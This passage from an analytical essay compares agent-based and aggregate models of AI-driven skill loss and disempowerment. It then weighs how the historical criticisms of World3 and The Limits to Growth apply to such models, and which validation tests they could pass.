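The threshold of return depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, it rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so a population can return to working alone even when the benefit of AI is considerably higher. How fast skill erodes doesn't affect this threshold, because people who have relied on AI for long enough have no skill left. The speed of erosion matters earlier, while adoption is still spreading. At an AI benefit of 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted tips into full adoption once 71% of people use AI if skill erodes slowly, and once 48% do if it erodes four times as fast.

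The two papers give different advice about AI tools that keep their users practising. Lambiotte assumes such tools slow the loss of skill, which leaves both thresholds unchanged. Frigerio and colleagues assume they raise the minimum skill, η, which can remove the second stable state. In their example with a timescale ratio of 1, removing it would require people to keep about 47% of full skill while using AI. Both papers cite the same experiment in high school mathematics, so deciding between the two assumptions would take a longer experiment that tests whether people who use such a tool for years level off at a useful skill or just lose it more slowly.

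### Same averages, opposite outcomes

Lambiotte also simulated populations that had the same adoption and average skill but differed in which people were skilled. Suppose two populations of 1,000 people each face an AI benefit of 0.6. In each population, 700 people use AI, 600 are fully skilled and the other 400 have no skill.

| | Skilled people working alone | Skilled AI users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
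| Population 1 | 270 of 300 | 330 of 700 | Everyone returns to working alone |
| Population 2 | 90 of 300 | 510 of 700 | Everyone uses AI |

These outcomes follow from the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations. In population 1, most people who work alone do well, so others copy them. In population 2, most people who work alone do badly, and the skilled AI users lose their skill before many of them switch back to working alone. Near this boundary, the same skill counts for about three times as much in someone working alone as in an AI user.

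Even the average skill of each group is not quite enough to predict the outcome. The least skilled people who work alone are the first to switch to AI, which raises the average skill of those still working alone. Suppose ten people work alone, five with a skill of 0.9 and five with 0.5, so their average is 0.7. If three of the less skilled people switch to AI, the average of the remaining seven is 0.79, although nobody has become more skilled.

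Lambiotte compared several ways of predicting how individual runs would end. These are the results for runs that started with 60% of people using AI.

| Prediction based on | Correct |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome overall | 55.0% |
| Average skill of the population | 80.8% |
| Adoption and the average skill of each group | 85.1% |
| Adoption, and the average and spread of skill in each group | 96.7% |
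| Other simulations with the same starting point | 96.2% |

An averaged model with five variables made the best prediction, and it did as well as rerunning the full simulation. An aggregate model can therefore be accurate if it tracks the right averages. Here the simulation of individuals was useful mainly for identifying those averages.

### A price cut that ends too late

To study temporary changes in AI's benefit, Lambiotte added some random switching, so that experts would always have a few AI users to copy. The population started with low adoption at an AI benefit of 0.6, where both states are stable. The benefit then rose to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returned to 0.6.

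If the increase lasted 15 units of time, adoption fell back in all 20 runs. It stayed high in 30% of runs when the increase lasted 16 units, and in all of them when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months. By then, enough people have lost their skill that working alone no longer looks attractive at the old price. The critical duration also depended on how fast skill eroded, ranging from about 37 units for the slowest erosion tested to 11 for the fastest.

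The sharp line between 15 and 17 weeks would probably blur in a real population, where people differ and prices reach them at different times. Less random switching moved the line to about 24 units and made it less sharp. But a company with enough money could try the strategy without knowing exactly where the line falls, by keeping prices low until customers would struggle to leave.

### What this changes in a loop map

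The loop maps of disempowerment contain a single variable for human skill. In these two models, delegation responds to the skill of people who still work without AI:

AI adoption → (−) skill of people working without AI → (−) AI adoption

In both models, the first link, from one person's use of AI to lower skill in others, exists because people switch between using AI and working alone. When adoption is high, many of those working alone have only recently stopped using AI and haven't regained their skill. If nobody ever switched back to working alone, the people working alone would stay skilled and this loop would disappear. In reality, AI use could also lower other people's skill through training, for example if firms that use AI stop teaching juniors, but that is a different link and needs its own evidence.

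Anyone who uses such a map to monitor an organization should therefore record skill separately for people who use AI and people who don't. It would also help to record how long each person has used AI. A recent user with years of unaided practice may behave the same today as a long-term user, but only the recent user can easily go back to working without AI.

The same problem could arise with human leverage if the people who can still refuse are not in a position to influence others. Neither paper tests this, because both study skill and adoption and do not model voters, strikes, wages or governments.

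### What simulating individuals costs

The rules that agents follow are assumptions, even if simulating individuals makes a model look realistic. In both papers, people copy others who earn more without considering whether they have the skill to do equally well. The workers in Caosun and Aral's model plan ahead, so they would behave differently. Small changes to the payoffs can also change the results. With a crowding cost of 1, Frigerio and colleagues' averaged model has only one stable state at any AI benefit, but it can have two again if crowding grows with the square of adoption instead. In Lambiotte's model with some crowding and random switching, the width of the range with two stable states shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 if skilled people get moderately more out of AI.

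Neither model has been fitted to data, and in both, anyone can meet anyone else. They include individual histories and chance but not the networks that mattered so much in the epidemic. In a network, a department of experts who mostly copy one another might resist AI for a long time, or a few admired users might lead a whole profession to adopt it.

Individual detail also makes a result harder to explain. The epidemic's aggregate model tracks four quantities whatever the population size, while the agent-based version needs four for every person, plus their contacts. A modeller who sees a surprising outcome must work out whether it came from a rule, the network, the starting conditions or luck. For instance, the threshold in *The enrichment paradox* appeared in its agent-based simulation well before the point where its averaged equations change behaviour. Agent-based models also take longer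 to run, which leaves less time to test other assumptions.

Adding detail about individuals also leaves less room for breadth. Rahmandad and Sterman give the example of a population model that follows every individual but takes birth and death rates as given. An aggregate model might treat everyone as one group but explain those rates through food, health care and pollution. In the aggregate version of their epidemic model, letting people reduce their contacts as cases rose cut the share infected from 98% to 19%, a larger change than any network produced. They assumed a strong reaction, with contacts falling by up to 85%, but the example shows how much omitting a feedback loop can change the results.

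### Choosing and combining the methods

An aggregate model is the better starting point when the question is how several parts of society affect one another and most of the data are totals, such as tax revenue or employment. Most of the argument about gradual disempowerment fits this description. An agent-based model is worth the effort when two groups with the same averages could plausibly behave differently and data exist on individual histories or contacts.

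An aggregate model and an agent-based model may give different results for reasons unrelated to the method. Kaplan and colleagues, using an aggregate model, favoured vaccinating everyone after a smallpox attack, while Halloran and colleagues, using an agent-based model, favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of infected people. When Kaplan's team put the other team's numbers into its own model, it closely reproduced their results. The conclusions had differed mainly because of assumptions such as population size and vaccination speed.

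Modellers can also combine the two methods. The simplest way is to split a stock, for example by tracking skill separately for people who use AI and people who don't. They can also simulate individuals first, find out which averages predict the outcome, and build a smaller model from those, as Lambiotte did. A full hybrid keeps both levels running together. In a model of AI and politics, each simulated month might work like this:

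1. Each worker decides whether to use AI, based on their own skill, their colleagues' results and the price.
2. The program adds up these decisions to get total AI use, wages and the profits of AI companies.
3. Ordinary stock-and-flow equations update tax revenue, lobbying and legal protection of human work.
4. The new prices and rules go back to the workers, who decide again the next month.

This would include individual detail where there is some evidence for it and keep politics aggregate, because even the aggregate political links are mostly assumed. The modeller should also run the hybrid with identical workers who all mix freely. If the result differs from that of a purely aggregate model with the same assumptions by more than chance would explain, the two levels are probably connected incorrectly.

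## Do the criticisms of The Limits to Growth apply to these models?

Critics attacked both World3 and World2, the smaller model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*, as soon as the books came out. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) surveyed the first years of the dispute, which went on for decades. *New Truths Begin as Heresies* (Lane, 2019) defends both studies but admits that their reputation can make them feel like the worst thing that ever happened to system dynamics. Several of the objections are more serious for models of AI than for World3, and a few are less serious.

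### Equations without data

The economist William Nordhaus complained in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973) that none of World2's 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships came from data or empirical studies. The chemist Ugo Bardi replies in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that Forrester and the World3 team did use historical data to set their models' constants, but left the data off their graphs to keep the graphs clear. Hecox adds that Forrester ran World2 from 1900 to 1970 to check that it followed historical patterns.

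The sharpest exchange was about population. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus said Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that Nordhaus had considered one equation in isolation. That equation gives the effect of income when food, crowding and pollution stay the same, but in the historical data they all changed at once. When Forrester and colleagues ran the whole model, the relationship between birth rates and income roughly matched the real one.

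The model's defenders were right that plotting one variable against another can mislead when other causes are also changing, and critics could easily make the same mistake with AI models. Suppose AI use lowers workers' skill by two points a year, but firms that buy AI also add training that raises it by three. Skill in those firms then rises by one point a year, even though AI itself lowers it. A critic who plotted skill against AI use would wrongly conclude that the model had the wrong sign for AI's effect on skill.

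But a modeller can always name something else that changed, so this defence could excuse any equation. The whole model has to reproduce the data, and even then it may do so for the wrong reason. Nordhaus's objection also fits World3 less well than he thought. He believed World3 shared World2's assumption, but in Hecox's description of World3, rising industrial output per person lowers population growth.

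The lack of data is a bigger problem for the political loops of disempowerment than it was for World3. The World3 team had seventy years of records on population and industry, whereas generative AI has been in wide use for only a few years, and there is no accepted measure of human leverage, let alone a historical record of it. The objection is weaker for the skill loop, because researchers can randomly give AI to some people and not others, which nobody could do with industrial growth.

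Critics of World3 also had trouble checking it. Hecox reports that the full equations came out more than two and a half years after the book, although a few groups saw drafts. Modellers of AI can avoid this problem by publishing their equations and code with their results. For example, readers can find the error about recovery time in *The enrichment paradox* only because Park and colleagues published their equations.

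### Prices and technology

Nordhaus also objected that the people in World2 are "dumb lemmings". When resources run short in the model, prices don't rise, and firms don't economize or recycle. Technology doesn't improve either, although he cited studies that found output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century.

He says World2 starts with enough resources for 400 years at the current rate of use. A simple calculation shows how much the assumption about technology matters. Suppose the world has 400 units of a resource, uses one unit in the first year, and increases its output by 4% a year.

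| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | Resource lasts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72 years |
| 1% | 88 years |
| 3% | 172 years |
| 5% | Forever |

In the last row, total use never exceeds about 83 units. Robert Boyd made a similar point in 1972 by adding technology to Forrester's model. With a technological optimist's assumptions, the collapse disappeared.

The World3 team did test optimistic assumptions about technology, and Hecox reports that growth still ended in collapse before 2100. But some of the improvements had a fixed limit. The most optimistic assumption about pollution was a cut to a quarter of the 1970 level. In the example, cutting resource use to a quarter, with no further improvement, makes the resource last 106 years instead of 72. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether technology would improve once or keep improving.

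They also disagreed about how society responds to problems. *Models of Doom* (1973), a book by Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, is the most carefully argued rebuttal, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. In it, Marie Jahoda argues that people can change course dramatically when they find conditions intolerable. Hecox accepts that World3 contains no such process, but says the critics never explained why they ignored the delay before people recognize a problem.

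Technology relieves scarcity in World3, but in a model of disempowerment it leads people to delegate more to AI, so faster progress does not automatically improve the outcome. Progress could still help if it produced better tools for teaching people or checking AI's work. To be fair to optimists, a modeller should therefore let those tools improve separately from the AI that replaces people.

Nordhaus's own views suggest that the objection about prices is strong against models of skill but weak against models of political power. He expected rising prices to signal shortages of resources that somebody can own, such as coal, ores and oil. He did not expect prices to protect clean air and water, and thought people might have to rely on politics for those. A worker's skill is like coal, because employers pay for it and may pay more when it becomes scarce. Citizens' leverage over the state is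 more like clean air, because no market sets a price for it, and politics is a poor substitute for prices if people are losing political influence.

### Small changes, different endings

Critics said that small changes to World3's numbers could turn collapse into growth. Vermeulen and de Jongh tested this in 1976 and found that small parameter changes could substantially alter the collapse. The World3 team, by contrast, had found that even large changes in the data rarely altered the general pattern.

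Both can be true, because several small changes together can have an effect that none of them has alone. In the earlier model of capacity and limits, suppose capacity grows at 20% of the unrestrained gap and limits grow at 19% of it. Capacity then grows without end. Raising the rate for limits by 3% of its value, to 19.57%, doesn't stop the growth, nor does lowering the rate for capacity by 3%, to 19.4%, but making both changes does. A modeller who varied one number at a time would wrongly conclude that the result is robust.

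But some of the critics' tests were unfair. The Sussex group argued that starting the model in 1850 would shift the collapse by twenty years. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) cites Bardi's reply that anyone who changes the starting year must also reset the other numbers to match the historical record.

Sensitivity is a more serious problem for a model with two stable states, but only for starting points near the boundary between them. In the invented office where delegation above 30% becomes self-sustaining, making managers' corrections 10% stronger or weaker moves the boundary to 33% or 27%. If 1,000 such offices started at levels spread evenly from 0 to 100%, moving the boundary from 27% to 33% would change the outcome for about 60 of them. It would be more useful to report which starting points lead to a different outcome, and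 whether any real organizations are near them, than to call the model sensitive or robust.

### One number for the whole world

World3 combines all long-lived pollutants into one quantity. Hecox quotes a chapter of *Models of Doom* that says this distracts from urgent local problems that people could still solve. Other critics expected bad local pollution to provoke a cleanup long before the whole world was in danger.

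Suppose pollution is 55 in one region and 5 in each of nine others, and people demand action at 50. The average is 10, so a model that tracked the average would predict no reaction, even though people in the first region are already protesting. If their protest led to a national law, the model would miss the start of a balancing loop.

AI could affect occupations just as unevenly. Translators might lose most of their work while average employment barely changed, and if they campaigned, the result might be rules that protected other workers too. An average can also hide danger. If every government ministry stayed competent except the one that audits AI, a national competence score would hardly drop, even though nobody could check the AI systems the other ministries used. Modelling each occupation or institution separately would deal with both problems, but only if data exist for each one.

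### When people see the policy coming

Economists have a more general objection, made famous by Robert Lucas in 1976, to models with fixed rules of behaviour. A rule that described people's behaviour well in the past may fail when policy changes, because people take the new policy into account.

Suppose firms in a country hire 100 junior staff a month, and the government announces a subsidy that will start in six months and eventually raise hiring to 120 a month. A model with fixed rules predicts 100 hires a month until the subsidy starts. Real firms might wait for the money, hiring only 80 a month before the subsidy starts and 140 a month just after. An analyst who compared the months just before and after the start would attribute 60 extra hires a month to the subsidy, three times its lasting effect.

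A system dynamics modeller can answer part of this objection by making expectations a stock that changes as people learn. Expectations already have a causal role in Kulveit and colleagues' anticipatory disinvestment. But the modeller still has to decide how people form expectations, and that rule may change too. This is especially likely with AI, because how people use one generation of tools may be a poor guide to how they will use the next. A rate of delegation estimated from office workers using chatbots might not apply once those workers have agents that complete whole projects.

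A published model can also change behaviour. Hecox notes that Forrester left out how people's values might change if they recognized the danger. Some critics feared instead that dire predictions would leave people feeling helpless. Forecasts of mass automation could likewise lead people to resist it or make them feel helpless.

### Did the modellers assume the conclusion?

Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth* says that, taken separately, population and industrial production in the MIT model, World3, can grow indefinitely, while food supply, resource use and pollution have maximum levels. Together, these assumptions already imply that growth must end. Collapse also depends on delays and on how much damage the overshoot does, so the World3 team had to use simulation to work out how growth would end.

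The same distinction applies to models of AI. Sahoo's equation for institutional capacity can only produce decline or no change, and Huang and Vishnoi's equations always have two stable end states, so neither result is evidence about the world. But Huang and Vishnoi's result that better AI never raises the basin boundary was not obvious from the equations and needed a proof, and researchers can test it.

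One remedy is a model that people with opposing views can all use. In *World Models*, Hughes (1985) examined why global models gave such different forecasts, comparing the modellers' general views of the world, the structure of their models, and their choice of data and parameters. He then described a model flexible enough to take on the characteristics of the others. A similar model of AI could let users switch on Humayoon's assumption that tax revenue falls, or Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that AI profits replace taxes on wages. Users could then see whether a different result came from a different number or a different causal claim.

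Some disagreements would remain. *The World Model Controversy* (2005) concludes that the two sides disagreed about facts, theories, principles and values. Similarly, people who agreed on how much skill AI users lose could still disagree about whether the loss matters.

### Do later data support World3?

Researchers have since compared World3 with what happened. They use four main scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* and its later editions:

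- the standard run, which ends in collapse as resources run out;
- a run with twice the resources, which ends in collapse from pollution;
- a run that also has very rapid technological progress, in which rising costs lead to decline but not collapse;
- the stabilized world, in which values and policies change as well and there is no collapse.

Guliyeva and colleagues summarize the main comparisons with world data on quantities such as population, industrial output and food. The later comparisons use World3-03, the 2004 version of the model.

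| Comparison | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turner (2008) | 1970–2000 | Closest to the standard run |
| Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) | 1995–2012 | Several differences from the run with twice the resources |
| Herrington (2021) | Up to 2020 | Closest to the runs with twice the resources and with rapid technology; furthest from the stabilized world |
| Nebel and colleagues (2023) | Eight data series, used to adjust 35 of the model's values | Between the standard run and the run with twice the resources |

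The model therefore resembled the world well enough for several decades that Nordhaus's jibe that it could equally describe an ant colony looks unfair. The comparisons don't support the stronger claim by Guliyeva and colleagues that later work has largely overturned the early criticisms. The scenarios that fit best in 2021 include one that ends in collapse and one that doesn't, so the data have not shown which ending to expect.

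In the resource example, without any improvement in technology, 100 units last about 41 years, 200 last 56 and 400 last 72. Yearly use is the same in all three cases for the first 40 years, so 40 years of data that matched the model perfectly would confirm that use grows by 4% a year but would not show how much of the resource is left.

Nebel and colleagues' recalibrated model still collapses because resources run out, with a later and higher peak than in the standard run. Their study is the most systematic of the four, but anyone who adjusts 35 values to fit eight data series should expect a good match. The study would be more convincing if they had set the values using data up to, say, 2000 and the model had then predicted the next twenty years better than simple trends did.

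Total output can also match a scenario while its components differ from it. Pasqualino and colleagues found that industry had become less productive than the scenario assumed, while services had grown much more, helped by information technology and finance. Food production had risen with less damage to land. An economy that moves from factories to services might approach its limits differently even if its total output matched the prediction.

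Defenders of The Limits to Growth sometimes argue both that its model was never a forecast and that the data have followed its curves for a few decades. These arguments do not fit together well. Lane says that the original studies offered insight into policy, not forecasts, which is a reasonable answer to a critic who points out a wrong date. But if we accept that answer, a few decades of agreement with the data can't count for much in the model's favour.

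Comparing curves would be even less informative for a model of disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' simulation, wages rise before they collapse, so a decade of rising wages would fit both their account and one in which AI simply made everyone richer. Researchers would learn more by checking the mechanism. Growth ends in World3's standard run because extracting resources takes a growing share of capital, so they could check whether that is happening. For AI, they could ask whether people can still do and check the work without it, and whether employers would be worse off if those people left.

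### Adding data centres to World3

Guliyeva and colleagues asked whether World3-03 could help researchers study the environmental effects of computing. They first tried to build a complete AI sector, but it needed too much data, so they added one source of pollution instead. In their version, a share of industrial output goes to AI. The model converts that spending into carbon emissions and electronic waste, and both become less harmful per unit of spending over time. It then adds this pollution to the pollution from industry and farming in its stock of long-lived pollutants.

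The model was run from 1900 to 2100 with and without the new source. The table shows how much the new source raised the results.

| Year | Long-lived pollution | Ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2040 | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| 2060 | 21.7% | 7.1% |
| 2080 | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| 2100 | 45.4% | 10.7% |

Pollution peaked later and 4% higher. The gap in 2100 was 45%, but pollution had fallen from its peak in both runs by then, so a given absolute difference was a larger percentage.

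Guliyeva and colleagues conclude that World3-03 is a viable tool for such questions, and they present their results as a proof of concept rather than a forecast. The study shows that the model still works when AI is added to it. But pollution rose because they added a source of it, and the same would happen in any model that keeps a running total of pollution. The size of the rise depends on values that they say could be wrong by a factor of ten.

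The study leaves the rest of World3 unchanged, so AI doesn't make workers more productive, replace them or use up scarce minerals. It therefore does not test any claim about disempowerment. To test one, a modeller would have to add skill, wages and political influence, which would make World3 a largely new model. The original would mainly supply limits on energy and materials, and its single world total would hide where data centres compete with households for power or water.

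### Which tests could a model of AI pass now?

In 1980, Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of tests for building confidence in a system dynamics model. Yaman Barlas argued in 1996 that modellers should test a model's structure before they ask whether its output looks right, because a wrong structure can produce the right curve. He also recommended comparing patterns, such as trends and the timing of cycles, rather than individual data points. No test proves a model true, and Lane (2022) notes in *Fons et origo* that Forrester's approach to validation always included an element of judgement.

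The table applies some of the main tests to models of disempowerment.

| Test | What it asks | Prospects now |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does each link match what people know about the real system? | Partly possible for skill; weak for politics |
| Parameters | Does each number stand for something real, and is its value plausible? | Possible in small models, but few values come from data |
| Units | Do both sides of each equation have the same units? | Possible with tasks, people and money; difficult with 0-to-1 scales |
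| Extreme conditions | Does the model behave sensibly when an input is zero or enormous? | Possible now |
| Sensitivity | Do plausible changes in the numbers alter the conclusion? | Possible now |
| Family members | Can the same equations describe other systems of the same kind? | Possible now, using older technologies and oil states |
| Past behaviour | Does the model reproduce historical patterns? | Not yet possible for the full process |
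| Changed policy | Does it correctly predict what happens after an intervention? | Possible in experiments within organizations |

Testing a model under extreme conditions takes almost no effort, requires no data, and catches real errors. Huang and Vishnoi's model behaves sensibly when the AI has no skill at all, because everyone with any skill delegates less and less. Sahoo's equation fails the test because lost capacity never returns, however many experts an institution hires.

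The family-member test could make up for some of the missing history. The same model of skill loss should describe pilots who use autopilots, drivers who use satellite navigation and the company that forgot how to do its own accounts. The modeller may change the learning rates and the quality of the technology between cases, but not the equations. The test should also include cases where people kept their skills, since a model that always predicts loss would pass a test that included only losses.

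A modeller could test the political part of a model by replacing AI profits with oil revenue and checking whether the same equations describe both Norway and countries with weak institutions. If the equations predicted that every oil-rich state would neglect its citizens, they would be missing whatever protected Norway. A model that passed would still not be ready for AI, because AI might also write propaganda, staff ministries and replace police forces, which oil cannot do.

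Experiments can test a model's predictions about skill under a changed policy. Before the experiment suggested earlier, in which half of a company's teams practise without AI, a modeller could publish two predictions of how much the groups will differ after a year, one from the feedback model and one from a simpler model without feedback. If both models predicted the result equally well, the experiment would support the claim that practice preserves skill but not the claim that lost skill drives further delegation.

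Passing some of these tests would not make a model suitable for every use. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a RAND paper on World2 and World3, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated their model's value as a policy tool. A skill model that passed the tests on structure, units and extreme conditions could reasonably guide the design of an experiment. A government using it to decide how many doctors to train would also need measured rates of learning and forgetting, and evidence that the model had predicted the results of at least one intervention.
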